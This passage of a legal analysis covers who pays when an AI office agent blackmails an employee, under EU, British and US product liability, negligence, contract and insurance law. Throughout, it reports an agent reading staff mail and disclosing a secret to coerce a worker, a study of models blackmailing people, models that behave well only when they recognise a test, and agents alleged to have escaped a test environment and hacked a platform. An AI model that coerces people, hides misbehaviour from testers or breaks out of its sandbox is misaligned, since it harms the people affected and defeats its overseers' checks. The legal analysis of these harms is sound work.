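The directive does not compensate her for the fear she felt before she became ill. The disclosure of her affair does not entitle her to compensation by itself either, because under recital 24 privacy infringements, discrimination and pure economic loss should not trigger liability on their own. She would have to claim for the disclosure under the GDPR. A worker who lost a promotion because an agent wrote a biased appraisal would also have no claim under the directive, unless the experience made him ill.

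Lost data is covered only if the owner did not use it for work. If an agent wipes an office laptop, an employee can claim for her family photographs but not for her sales records.

Dana can sue several parties under Article 8. The supplier counts as the agent's manufacturer. The developer counts as the manufacturer of a component, and is liable if a defect in its model made the agent defective. This applies even if the model runs on the developer's own servers, because the directive covers software however the customer accesses it. If either company is outside the EU, Dana can also sue its importer or its authorised representative in the EU, which is useful because most leading developers are American or Chinese.

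Free and open-source software is exempt if it is supplied outside any commercial activity. A supplier that builds such a model into a paid product is liable for the model's defects, but the developer is not. Some companies give models away to attract customers to their paid services and may well dispute that this is a commercial activity.

### What makes an agent defective

Under Article 7, a court judges whether an agent is defective by the safety that the public at large may expect, even if Dana's IT department expected less. The court must consider all the circumstances, including the agent's design and instructions, its foreseeable use, its ability to learn and its interaction with other products.

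The public is surely entitled to expect that a program for handling correspondence will not blackmail staff. The supplier's best reply is that the employer made the agent dangerous by giving it access to every mailbox and removing human approval. That reply is weak if the product offered those settings, because the supplier should have foreseen that customers would use them. Foreseeable use even includes some misuse, such as predictable lapses of concentration by machine operators.

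The supplier also cannot protect itself by warning that its agent may coerce people. Under Recital 31, a company cannot avoid liability by listing every conceivable side effect. A specific instruction, such as that the agent must never have access to private mail, is more useful to the supplier because it forms part of the product's presentation and affects how people can reasonably be expected to use the product.

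Under Recital 32, a company whose design lets a product "develop unexpected behaviour" stays liable if that behaviour hurts someone. This is more naturally read to mean that a manufacturer cannot defend itself by saying it never expected the behaviour. A literal reading would make the supplier liable for almost any unexpected harm, but recitals cannot replace the articles, and Article 7 still requires a defect. The narrower reading still helps Dana considerably, because it removes the foreseeability argument that causes her so much trouble in negligence.

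Article 7(3) provides that a product is not defective solely because a better one exists or comes out later. The fall in Claude's blackmail rate from 96% to zero therefore does not prove that the older model was defective. She can still use the 96% figure as evidence of how the older model behaved.

She may also be able to rely on what the agent did to other people. Recital 30 allows a court to treat a product as defective without examining it if another from the same production series has already proved defective, and copies of software are much more alike than physical goods. The supplier would reply that each customer's agent has its own instructions and access, so a threat in one office proves little about the agent in another.

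A supplier might also argue that Dana was hurt by information, which the directive does not treat as a product. In *VI v KRONE-Verlag* (2021), a reader of an Austrian newspaper followed its advice to leave grated horseradish on her foot for hours, when the columnist had meant minutes. The Court of Justice held, under the 1985 directive, that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. Dana's case is different because the software searched her mail, picked out a secret and sent it to her colleagues, whereas the newspaper only printed advice that the reader followed. According to recital 13, software can cause damage "through its execution".

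### Evidence and presumptions

Under Article 9, once Dana presents enough facts to make her claim plausible, the court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, but only as far as is necessary and proportionate. Trade secrets do not automatically exempt a document from disclosure, since the court can limit who sees it. The court can also require the company to present technical material in an understandable form, and may expect it to compile a new document.

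Once she has the agent's message, she could ask the supplier for its test results, its standing instructions to the agent and reports of similar incidents. But the directive does not regulate disclosure by third parties, so if the employer holds the logs and is not a defendant, she would have to use national procedural rules or a data protection request to get them.

Article 10 then provides several presumptions. If Dana proves the condition for one of them, the court assumes the defect or the causal link unless the company disproves it.

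| What Dana shows | What the court presumes | How well it fits her case |
|---|---|---|
| The defendant failed to disclose relevant evidence | Defect | Well, if the supplier withholds its tests or logs |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this damage | Defect | Poorly for now, because her agent is probably not high-risk under the AI Act |
| An obvious malfunction caused the damage in foreseeable use | Defect | Fairly well, though the supplier will dispute that it was obvious |
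| The product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect | Causal link | Uncertain, because there are few similar cases to compare |
| Proof is excessively difficult, and a defect or causal link is likely | Defect, causal link or both | Well for the defect, less so for the cause of her illness |

The directive's example of an obvious malfunction is a glass bottle that explodes. A blackmail message from an AI office assistant seems almost as obvious, since nobody would think the assistant was working properly. The supplier might argue that the software ran without error and that only an expert could say why it produced the message. But the presumption exists so that claimants don't have to provide that explanation.

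The last presumption is a good fallback for proving the defect. Under Recital 48, which mentions machine learning as a source of complexity, a claimant need not explain an AI system's characteristics or how they make her case harder to prove. She only has to show that a defect is likely. But a psychiatrist can give evidence about the causes of her depression without understanding the agent, so a court may see no excessive difficulty in deciding whether the threat or the strain of the affair made her ill.

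The threshold may vary between countries. Lanphear, Speier and Vandenberghe (2026), three Reed Smith lawyers who write for a blog aimed at defence lawyers, report that Finland and Sweden have left the word "excessive" out of their drafts. They find this "particularly concerning" and expect claimants to choose the most favourable courts. The directive does not expressly let states change this test, so the Court of Justice may have to decide whether the two drafts are compatible with the directive.

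### The defences

A manufacturer can ordinarily escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after it put the product on the market. Article 11(2) removes this defence if the defect comes from software, an update or a missing safety update within the manufacturer's control. A supplier keeps that control while it can still send updates to the agent. If its 2028 update causes an agent sold in 2027 to threaten staff, it therefore cannot escape liability by showing that the agent was safe when sold. It has a better case if it supplied a fix and the employer failed to install it.

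The most important defence in AI cases is that nobody could have discovered the defect. The defendant must prove this against the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, and its own ignorance is irrelevant. Anthropic's published study makes the defence hard to prove for anyone selling an email agent in 2027. A supplier could accept that the general danger was known but argue that its own model behaved well whenever it recognised a test, which hid the fault. Such a fault would be hard for the supplier's engineers to find, but researchers have also published evidence that models can recognise tests, so a court could expect the supplier to check for this. Reed Smith report that Finland will continue to exclude the defence, while Germany keeps it for most products.

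The developer has a separate defence under Article 11(1)(f) if the defect is attributable to the design of the supplier's product or to the supplier's instructions. It might point out that the supplier told the model to pursue its goal whatever the consequences and gave it no way to ask a human for help. Dana would answer that a safe model should refuse to blackmail anyone, regardless of the supplier's instructions. Anthropic's tests support her, because some models blackmailed Kyle even without a goal that conflicted with the company's.

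Under Article 13, the supplier cannot use the employer's carelessness to reduce its liability to Dana. It can use her own fault to do so, but she hardly caused the threat by keeping private messages in her work mailbox. Under Article 15, a contract cannot limit her rights either. She normally has three years to sue from when she knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and the company responsible, with an overall limit of ten years from when the product reached the market.

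### When the employer becomes a manufacturer

An employer that builds its own agent may also be strictly liable. Article 4(10)(c) defines a manufacturer to include anyone who "develops, manufactures or produces a product for their own use". This would apply even if the employer never sold the agent, because first using it in the course of business counts as putting it into service. Dana could then claim without proving negligence, which would be hard against a careful employer. She could also obtain the employer's logs under Article 9.

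It is less clear what counts as developing an agent. An employer whose engineers write the software that connects a model to the company's mail has plainly developed one. An HR manager who types a job description into a supplier's agent builder has done much less, although the result may look like a new agent to the staff. The more complete the builder, the easier it is to say that the manager only used the supplier's product.

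Article 8(2) offers a second route. A person who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then puts it into service, counts as its manufacturer. Unless product safety rules set a different threshold, the modification must change the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's risk assessment did not foresee. It must also create or change a hazard, or increase the risk. Prompts, tools and permissions fit this definition to different degrees:

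- **Prompts.** Telling an agent to be firm about deadlines is ordinary use, because suppliers expect customers to write instructions. Telling a mail-sorting agent to persuade unwanted staff to resign changes its purpose, and is much more likely to be a substantial modification.
- **Tools.** Suppose the IT department writes its own connection between the agent and the personnel database, which the supplier never offered. The agent can now do something new and dangerous. Recital 18 says that a manufacturer does not consent to a connection merely by making it technically possible, so the employer has probably become a manufacturer.
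- **Permissions.** Switching off approval makes the agent more dangerous, but the supplier provided the switch and should have considered its use in the risk assessment. This is probably not a substantial modification, so the supplier remains the only manufacturer of the agent as a whole.

Dana's employer is probably not a manufacturer, because it only changed permissions. An employer that retrained the model on its own staff's correspondence would be much more likely to count as one. Even then, it could escape liability by proving that the defect was in a part it had not changed.

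In countries such as Germany, where accident insurance bars most injury claims against employers, a court would also have to decide whether the directive overrides that bar. Article 15 prohibits national law from limiting a manufacturer's liability under the directive, but under recital 11 the directive does not affect social security and insurance schemes.

### Product liability in Britain

The *Consumer Protection Act 1987* also makes producers strictly liable for defective products, and its definition of personal injury includes impairment of a person's mental condition. But the Act applies to "goods" and electricity, which is a difficulty for Dana because software may not count as goods. In *St Albans City and District Council v International Computers Ltd* (1996), faulty software led a council to overestimate its population and set a local tax too low. Sir Iain Glidewell said in the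 Court of Appeal that a disk carrying a program is goods but the program alone is not.

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce takes a similar view. According to Freshfields, it thinks the Act is likely to apply only in relatively narrow circumstances, mainly where AI forms part of a physical product. An agent that came installed on an office laptop might therefore qualify, while an identical one that staff reach through a browser probably would not, though it is hard to see why Dana's rights should depend on how the agent was supplied.

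An article from the barristers' chambers Outer Temple calls the distinction "increasingly anachronistic". It relies on *The Software Incubator v Computer Associates* (2021), in which the Court of Justice held that supplying downloaded software could be a sale of goods under the EU's rules on commercial agents. The argument is somewhat persuasive, but the customers in that case paid for a perpetual licence, whereas most employers subscribe to an agent that runs on somebody else's servers, which looks more like a service.

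Parliament may change the Act. The Law Commission is reviewing it, including how it applies to AI, and published a consultation paper on 8 October 2026. Responses are due by 14 January 2027. The Law Commission's *Product liability* page lists proposals to keep the existing defences but update them for digital products, and to restart the overall time limit when a producer substantially modifies a product. Any new law will probably come too late to help a worker harmed in 2026.

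In its October 2026 budget, the government promised a 2027 consultation on who should be liable for cyber breaches, which will build on the commission's review (Martin, 2026, *UK to look at making software companies liable for cyber breaches*). Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights has asked for broader change. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), it criticises the law for failing to target the companies that create and shape AI systems, and argues that responsibility should lie with those best able to prevent harm.

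### Product liability in the United States

American product liability is mostly state law, and courts have long disagreed about whether software is a product. In *Winter v G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people who relied on an encyclopedia of mushrooms picked poisonous ones and needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court refused to treat the book's contents as a product, but suggested that software that fails to work as designed might be one.

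The leading decision on AI is *Garcia v Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia's fourteen-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself after months of conversations with chatbots on the Character.AI app. She sued Character Technologies and Google, claiming among other things that the app was a defective product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the case continue. The judge held that the app was a product for claims about its design, such as its failure to check users' ages, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in the conversations.

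Dana should therefore complain more about the agent's design, such as the lack of a mandatory approval step, than about the wording of its message. The judge also allowed a claim against Google as an alleged component maker, on the basis that it had helped integrate its model into the app. That reasoning would help Dana more against a developer that worked closely with the supplier than against one that only sold access to its model. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeal court will review the decision, and other judges do not have to follow it.

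If the agent is a product, Dana must show that its design is defective. States use two main tests. Under the first, a design is defective if the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Under the second, courts weigh the design's risks against its benefits, and often require the claimant to identify a reasonable alternative design. In *Barker v Lull Engineering* (1978), California's Supreme Court allowed claimants to use either test, and under the second it required the manufacturer to justify the design.

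The first test suits Dana because an office worker needs no technical knowledge to say that software should not threaten her. But the same court held in *Soule v General Motors* (1994) that this test is unsuitable where ordinary experience does not show how safely a complex product should perform. The supplier would argue that jurors have no experience of autonomous agents. Under the second test, Dana could propose the same agent with an approval step for messages about staff. She could also propose a safer model if one was available at the time, so American law may give more weight than EU law to improvements in later models.

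A worker does not need to have been the customer to hold the developer or supplier liable. In *Elmore v American Motors* (1969), California extended strict liability to bystanders after a car's drive shaft fell and the car hit another vehicle. The court reasoned that bystanders need more protection than buyers because they have no chance to inspect the product. A worker whose employer chooses the agent has no chance to inspect it either.

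Dana's largest obstacle is that her injury is emotional. American courts often refuse compensation for emotional harm unless the victim also suffered a physical injury or was in physical danger. Florida's courts are among the strictest. In *R.J. v Humana of Florida* (1995), a man whom a laboratory had wrongly told he had HIV could not recover for his mental anguish without showing a physical injury. California's courts allowed a claim for serious distress in *Molien v Kaiser Foundation Hospitals* (1980), where a hospital had wrongly told the claimant's wife that she had syphilis. Dana's diagnosed depression might therefore support a claim in California but not in Florida, though the supplier could still deny that it owed her a duty.

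Cases against OpenAI may soon clarify the point. In February 2026 a San Francisco court coordinated twelve of them, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The claimants allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions or encouraged suicide. Some cases concern deaths and others involve living users. Tech Observer's *OpenAI Faces Product Liability Lawsuit Over Alleged ChatGPT Harm* (2026) reports a separate claim by Paul Hebert, who alleges psychological harm and says that OpenAI did not respond to four suicide notifications. Claimants may combine several legal arguments. For example, Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) pleads both defective design and failure to warn under strict liability and again under negligence.

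Unlike Dana, who did not choose to deal with the agent, those claimants chose to talk to ChatGPT, often for months, and OpenAI can argue about how they used it. But OpenAI supplied its chatbot directly to them, whereas two other companies stood between the developer and Dana and made decisions of their own.

### Negligence by the developer or supplier

In England, negligence is Dana's main claim against these companies because the 1987 Act probably does not cover the agent. Since *Donoghue v Stevenson* (1932), manufacturers have owed a duty of care to people their products may foreseeably injure, even without a contract. But that case law developed from cases of physical injury. In *Page v Smith* (1995), a driver recovered damages for a psychiatric illness after a minor car crash because the other driver could have foreseen some physical injury. Nobody would expect an email program to cause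 physical injury, so a court might refuse to impose a duty on its maker. Dana has an easier claim against her employer, which already owes her a duty of care that can cover her mental health.

According to Freshfields, the Taskforce considers careless developers of narrowly targeted applications more likely to be liable for foreseeable harm. It considers developers of general-purpose models less likely, in most circumstances, to be liable for uses that were unforeseeable or that others had not tested sufficiently. On this view, a claim is more likely to succeed against the supplier than against the model's developer, because the supplier knew that its product would read staff mail and write to staff.

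In its discussion of causation, the Taskforce seems to go further, saying that a developer or deployer is "highly likely" to be liable for an AI's autonomous acts unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. If a criminal uses a knife to hurt someone, that normally breaks the chain of causation between the knife's manufacturer and the injury. Deliberate misuse of AI usually breaks the chain too, unless the system was obviously dangerous or the company should have prevented the misuse. An AI's own decision generally does not, because otherwise there might be no person left to hold responsible.

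The statement therefore removes one defence, but Dana still has to prove that the defendant owed her a duty and was careless. The Taskforce's phrase "a developer and/or deployer" also does not specify which of them would be liable in a case like hers. According to Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*, the Taskforce thinks much will depend on what the AI can do, how autonomous it is, and how far somebody supervised it or should have.

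To prove carelessness, Dana would compare what the company did with what was practical at the time. A developer that released a model for office agents in 2027 without testing it for coercion would struggle to defend that decision, since a method of testing had been public for well over a year. A developer that tested the model, trained it to refuse and published the remaining failures would have a respectable defence. HSF Kramer note that the Taskforce's January draft considered AI that finds unexpected ways to reach its objective, and what a reasonable programmer could have predicted, but by 2027 a programmer could hardly claim that blackmail was unexpected.

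A developer or supplier may remain responsible after the sale. A&O Shearman suggests that providing software updates could be a basis for finding that a developer has assumed a duty of care. A supplier that changes the model every few months cannot easily argue that its responsibility ended at the sale. If it ignores a report that the agent threatened someone in one office, a person the agent later harms in another office has a much stronger claim.

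Dana might also face three companies that each blame the others, because the developer's model was prone to coercion, the supplier's default settings were lax and the employer granted too much access. Mishcon de Reya explain that, according to the Taskforce's final statement, a claimant may only need to show that each breach "materially contributed to the damage" where several parties' breaches of duty contributed to a single harm but none was necessary or sufficient to cause it. English courts have used this approach in industrial disease and clinical negligence cases, and the Taskforce sees no reason in principle why it could not apply to AI. If narrower permissions alone would certainly have stopped the threat, Dana could not rely on this approach, but she could prove her case against the employer in the ordinary way.

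### The lawsuit over OpenAI's agents

A case in California may show how courts treat a developer whose agents acted without instructions. On 29 September 2026, the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI in San Francisco. LASST alleges that OpenAI's agents broke out of a testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (Bot Mutiny, *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach*, 2026). It argues that this violated California's computer crime law, and wants the court to stop the agents from hacking again (Constantin, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*, 2026). OpenAI says the claim is "completely without merit".

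LASST relies on section 1714.46, which bars the defence in California that the AI acted on its own. But the computer crime law also requires proof that OpenAI acted "knowingly", and removing a defence does not prove knowledge. Presumably to meet this requirement, the complaint alleges that OpenAI knew hundreds of agents were out of control without proper safeguards, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. If the court accepts that knowing about earlier misbehaviour is enough, an employee could make a similar argument against a company that had received reports of threats by its agents.

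The court may never reach that question. The nonprofit LASST brought the case, not Hugging Face, so the court may first have to decide whether LASST is entitled to sue. OpenAI was also running the agents itself, and the complaint calls it both developer and deployer. A ruling against OpenAI would therefore do little to settle whether a developer is liable when its customer chose the agent's permissions.

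Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that it could face claims from customers and users over the actions of rogue agents, but that the legal framework was unsettled, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Says Rogue AI Agents Pose Uncertain Legal Risk For Company* (2026). Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents* reports that the company also warned that claims could be large and unpredictable and that its contracts might not protect it. Dana may be neither a customer nor a user, so her claim is even less certain than the ones Anthropic describes.

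Dana could use the warning as evidence of foreseeability. Anthropic told investors in a filing that AI systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention", so it would find it hard to argue in court that an agent's independent threat was unforeseeable. The warning is not an admission that Anthropic would be liable, because companies that sell shares have to disclose risks and tend to list as many as they can. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, counts 93 pages of risk factors in the 335-page filing.

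## How the loss is divided between the companies

Dana will sue a company that is liable to her and can pay. That company can then try to recover part of the money from the others, depending on who was to blame and what their contracts provide. In England this dispute between the companies does not normally reduce what Dana receives, as long as one liable company is solvent or insured, but in some American states it can.

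### Joint liability and contribution

If an English court finds both the employer and the supplier liable for Dana's depression, she can recover the full award from either company, but she cannot collect it twice. Lawyers call this joint and several liability. If the supplier is insolvent, the employer has to bear the supplier's share as well.

The *Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978* lets the company that paid claim a contribution from anyone else who is liable for the same damage. The judge orders whatever is "just and equitable", based on how far each party caused the damage and how much it was to blame. In *Nelhams v Sandells Maintenance* (1995), an employer had lent a worker to another firm, where he fell from an unsecured ladder. The Court of Appeal held the employer liable because its duty was non-delegable, but made the other firm reimburse it in full. A&O Shearman report that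 the Taskforce expects a hospital trust to use the same Act against the developer of a faulty diagnostic tool. A careful employer could therefore try to recover all of Dana's award from a careless supplier.

These claims are limited to the "same damage", and in *Royal Brompton Hospital v Hammond* (2002) the House of Lords refused to extend that phrase to losses that were merely similar. If the supplier is liable for Dana's depression but did not breach data protection law, the employer cannot ask it to contribute to her compensation for the disclosure. If the supplier did breach its duties as a data processor, Article 82 of the GDPR makes each company liable for all the damage and lets the one that pays recover the other's share.

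The US Supreme Court held in *Northwest Airlines v Transport Workers Union* (1981) that an employer that pays an award under Title VII has no right under federal law to make another party contribute. An American employer that wants its supplier to share the cost of a harassment claim therefore needs a contract that provides for it.

### Article 12 of the EU directive

The European Union's new product liability directive also imposes joint and several liability. Under Article 12, Dana could recover everything from the supplier even if the defect was in the developer's model. The supplier could then pursue the developer under national law, as Article 14 provides. An employer that only uses the agent is not liable under the directive, so a supplier that wants the employer to share the cost would need a right to contribution under national law, which Article 13 leaves intact.

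Article 12(2) restricts claims against small software makers. Suppose a supplier builds its agent on a model from a firm of twenty people and agrees in the contract not to claim back compensation from that firm. If the model is defective, the supplier compensates Dana and cannot recover any of the money from the firm. The firm must have been a micro or small enterprise when it put the model on the market. The EU defines this as having fewer than 50 staff and a turnover or balance sheet of no more than €10 million. Partner and linked companies count towards these limits, so a small subsidiary of a large group may not qualify. A start-up that grows later seems to keep the protection for the model it sold while it was small.

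The leading developers are far too large to use the directive's waiver for small firms, but they can probably still cap what they owe a supplier. Article 14 leaves recourse to national law, and Article 15 bans contractual limits only "in relation to the injured person". A supplier might argue that by allowing small firms to agree such waivers, the directive implicitly forbids large ones to do so, but these two articles make that argument weak.

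### Recovery by a workers' compensation insurer

If an American workers' compensation insurer has paid Dana benefits and she then sues the supplier and wins, the insurer can usually recover that money from her damages. If she does not sue, the insurer can often sue the supplier itself. Suppose the insurer has paid $40,000 and a jury awards Dana $200,000 against the supplier. The insurer takes up to $40,000 of the award, usually less a share of her legal costs, and she keeps the rest, so the supplier ends up paying for benefits that the employer's insurer first provided.

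An employer might not be able to recover all the benefits it paid an injured worker if its own negligence contributed to the injury. In *Witt v Jackson* (1961), California's Supreme Court refused to let such an employer recover any of them. Later decisions instead reduced the recovery based on the employer's share of the fault.

The supplier has a harder time recovering from the employer, because most states protect employers from contribution claims as well as from the worker's own lawsuit. An employer can give up this protection by signing an indemnity, a promise to cover another company's loss. Illinois allows contribution claims but caps them at the amount of the employer's workers' compensation liability, under its Supreme Court's decision in *Kotecki v Cyclops Welding* (1991).

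In California, the worker can be left with part of the loss, because a defendant pays for non-economic losses such as pain and distress only in proportion to its share of the blame. In *DaFonte v Up-Right* (1992), which concerned a farm worker injured by a grape harvester, the state's Supreme Court applied this limit to the machine's manufacturer even though the worker could not sue his employer for the remainder. If a jury put half the blame on Dana's employer, she could lose half her compensation for distress.

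Germany's statutory accident insurers can also take over an injured employee's claim against an outside company, and Article 5 of the directive expressly allows claims by those who have taken over the injured person's rights. But German courts reduce the outside company's liability by the share the protected employer would have borne. That reduction is hard to reconcile with Article 13, under which a third party's conduct does not reduce a manufacturer's liability.

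### What the contracts provide

Developers' standard terms put most of the responsibility for an agent on the customer. Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, the customer is responsible for all activity under its account and must decide where human review of the model's output is appropriate. OpenAI, which also supplies employers directly by selling them ChatGPT Enterprise, deals with agents more directly in its *Service terms* (2026). Customers decide what access, authority and instructions to give its agents, which it calls "dots", and are "responsible for actions they take and content they share". They must also oversee each agent in a way that suits the task, including by reviewing its actions and communications. An employer that let such an agent write to staff unsupervised would break its contract with OpenAI as well as expose Dana to harm.

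Both companies promise to indemnify business customers only against intellectual property claims. The developer may pay if someone sues because an agent's output copied a protected work, but it makes no such promise if the agent threatens someone.

In return, Anthropic's customers must cover claims about the data they supply, or about use that breaks its usage policy or certain other rules. OpenAI's services agreement goes further and requires customers to cover claims related to any application they build on OpenAI's models. It also forbids using the service in a way that violates other people's rights. If an agent threatened an employee, OpenAI could argue that the customer had broken this rule. The customer would answer that it used the service to handle mail, and that the service produced the threat.

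Each developer limits its liability to what the customer paid in the previous twelve months. OpenAI's agreement makes exceptions for gross negligence and wilful misconduct, but Anthropic's cap does not. These OpenAI provisions come from the May 2025 version of the agreement. A later version took effect on 1 January 2026 and keeps both exceptions, according to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms. OpenAI's agreement excludes all liability for features in preview, which is a risk for an employer that gives an experimental agent access to its staff's mail.

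Whether a liability cap applies to contribution may depend on the cap's wording. The 1978 Act does not override an express contract term that regulates or excludes contribution. Anthropic's cap covers damages "arising out of or related to" its terms, including claims in negligence and strict product liability. OpenAI's cap covers liability "under the Agreement", so a customer could argue that it does not cover a statutory claim for contribution.

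None of this binds Dana, who did not sign the contract. PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) quotes the law firm FKKS as saying that contracts between businesses and vendors "do not bind consumers or regulators". A similar cap in her employment contract would not protect the employer either, because the *Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977* forbids businesses to limit their liability for personal injury caused by negligence.

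The same Act gives the employer less help against its supplier. In *Thompson v T Lohan (Plant Hire)* (1987), the driver of a hired excavator negligently killed a man, and the hire contract made the customer responsible for the driver's negligence. The Court of Appeal upheld the clause because it only determined which company paid and did not reduce the compensation owed to the man's widow. A cap on liability in a supplier's standard terms may still have to be reasonable. But Irish law governs Anthropic's contracts with British customers, so the English reasonableness test may not apply to them.

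### Dividing a loss of £200,000

The figures in this example are invented. Dana wins £200,000 in damages against her employer and the supplier for her depression, and collects all of it from the employer. The judge holds the supplier 60% responsible because it sold an agent with a faulty approval step, and the employer 40% responsible because it gave the agent access to every mailbox. The contract between the two companies either has no cap or caps everything the supplier owes the employer, including contribution, at £50,000.

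| | Without a cap | With a £50,000 cap |
|---|---|---|
| Dana receives | £200,000 | £200,000 |
| Supplier reimburses the employer | £120,000 | £50,000 |
| Employer bears in the end | £80,000 | £150,000 |
| Supplier bears in the end | £120,000 | £50,000 |

The cap moves £70,000 from the supplier to the employer, which now bears three quarters of the loss although it was less to blame.

The result may change if Dana collects from the supplier instead. The supplier pays her £200,000, recovers the employer's 40% share (£80,000) and bears the remaining £120,000. A cap on the supplier's liability to the employer does not reduce this amount, because the supplier paid Dana. To bear less, it would need an indemnity from the employer or would have to persuade the judge that a just division should reflect the cap.

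### The supplier in the middle

A supplier can owe its customer far more than it can recover from the developer. A&O Shearman calls companies in this position the "squeezed middle". Suppose the supplier in the example has no cap in its contract with the employer and pays the £120,000. It believes the model was at fault, but its contract with the developer caps the developer's liability at the previous twelve months' fees, which were £30,000. Even if the supplier proves the developer wholly responsible for the £120,000, it must bear £90,000 itself.

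OpenAI's terms can make the supplier's position worse. If Dana sues OpenAI over an agent that the supplier built, OpenAI can ask the supplier to cover the claim under an indemnity. The supplier's liability under that indemnity is unlimited, while OpenAI's liability to the supplier is normally limited to a year's payments. The supplier might still resist if OpenAI was careless, since English and Californian courts have traditionally been reluctant to read an indemnity as covering the protected company's own negligence.

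The supplier could try to pass the developer's cap on to its customers, but a large employer may refuse to accept it. The supplier may also have to argue its case twice, because Dana sues in court while both developers require arbitration of disputes with customers. Arbitration with Anthropic takes place in Dublin for European customers and in San Francisco for most others. A judge might blame the model for the threat and an arbitrator might later blame the supplier's instructions, in which case the supplier would bear the loss under both findings.

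### Logs as evidence of fault

A judge can divide responsibility only by finding out who did what, and the companies hold different parts of the record:

- The supplier usually has the agent's standing instructions, and the employer has whatever it added to them. They may show that somebody told the agent to pursue its goal at any cost.
- The employer's administrators can normally show who gave the agent access to a mailbox and when.
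- The product's activity log should show whether an approval step was on, and whether a manager approved the message to Dana or never saw it.
- The supplier and the developer know which version of the model was running. A change of model the day before the threat would point towards them.
- Test results and complaints from other customers, which show what the supplier and developer knew, are also in their hands.

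An employer may have access to some of the supplier's records. Under OpenAI's service terms, administrators of ChatGPT Enterprise may be able to see logs of how staff use it. Where the supplier is a data processor, the GDPR also requires it to give the employer the information needed to show that the supplier met its obligations. But an employer that cancels its contract in response to a threat may lose its best evidence. Under its May 2025 agreement, OpenAI deletes a customer's content within thirty days of termination unless the law requires it to keep the data, so the employer should export the logs before cancelling.

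Logs can also support an experiment. According to A&O Shearman, the Taskforce suggests that experts could run simulations with different inputs or guardrails to help prove causation. An expert might run the same model a hundred times on the same mail and instructions, first with access to every mailbox and then with access only to the customer mailbox. If the threats stopped when access was restricted, the employer's choice of permissions made a difference. If a different model made no threats even with full access, that would count against the developer. The experiment is much less useful if the developer has withdrawn the old model or if nobody recorded which model the agent was using.

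A court may draw inferences against a company that failed to keep a log, but even a complete log leaves out much of what matters in deciding who is to blame. It can show when an administrator switched off approvals, but not that the supplier's salesman had advised her to do it. The employer would need its emails with the supplier to prove that.

### Which insurance might pay

An insurer that covers the employer's loss normally takes over the employer's right to recover from the supplier, subject to any cap on that right. Ropes & Gray's *Old policies for new technology* points out that insurers did not design the usual business policies for AI, and that cover varies even between insurers selling the same type of policy.

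| Policy | What it might cover in Dana's case | Likely difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Employers' liability | The employer's liability for her depression | Distress without an illness |
| Employment practices | Harassment, retaliation and dismissal claims | Exclusions for bodily injury, which may include illness |
| Cyber | Costs and claims after the disclosure of her data | Whether the employer's own agent counts as an attacker |
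| Technology errors and omissions | The supplier's liability for a faulty service | Exclusions for injury or for AI |
| General liability | The supplier's or developer's liability for injuring her | New exclusions for generative AI |

Dana's depression is the easiest of her losses to insure in Britain. Most private employers must carry at least £5 million of employers' liability insurance for injury and disease arising from work. Under 1998 regulations, the insurer cannot refuse a claim on the ground that the employer failed to take reasonable care or keep specified records. If the employer becomes insolvent, Dana can claim directly against its insurer.

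Whether a cyber policy covers the loss may depend on what counts as an attack. *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (Rooprai and Saini, August 2026) reported that MSIG, QBE and Beazley were reviewing their wording. One problem was whether an autonomous system fits the usual definition of a cyber attacker. Dana's agent used access that her employer had given it, so an insurer could deny that there was any unauthorised access.

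### The exclusions of 2026

American insurers have begun to exclude AI from standard cover. The Insurance Services Office, which writes model policy wording for the industry, introduced two optional AI exclusions for general liability. Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* says that a form introduced in January 2026 lets insurers exclude bodily injury, property damage and advertising injury arising from generative AI. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* reports that Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers asked state regulators to approve exclusions, and that the regulators accepted more than 80% of the requests. Berkley went further with "absolute" exclusions in some policies for directors and for professional errors. Solicitors Journal's *Agentic AI and the law* says that most large insurers have adopted the standard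 general liability exclusion wording or something broader.

These exclusions matter more to the supplier and developer than to Dana's employer. General liability policies usually exclude injuries to the policyholder's own staff anyway, because other insurance covers them. Dana isn't the supplier's employee, so an exclusion for generative AI could leave the supplier to pay her from its own funds. This risk is a particular concern in the United States, where workers' compensation gives her a strong reason to sue the supplier.

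Many other policies do not mention AI. Insurers call this "silent" cover, and the insurer and the policyholder may disagree after a loss about whether the policy applies. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 55 types of AI threat with 26 insurance products, endorsements and sets of exclusions, and found a mixture of explicit cover, silence and exclusion. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) estimates that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI is silent, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks*. AIUC has an interest in that conclusion because it sells insurance for AI agents, and some in the industry consider such warnings overblown.

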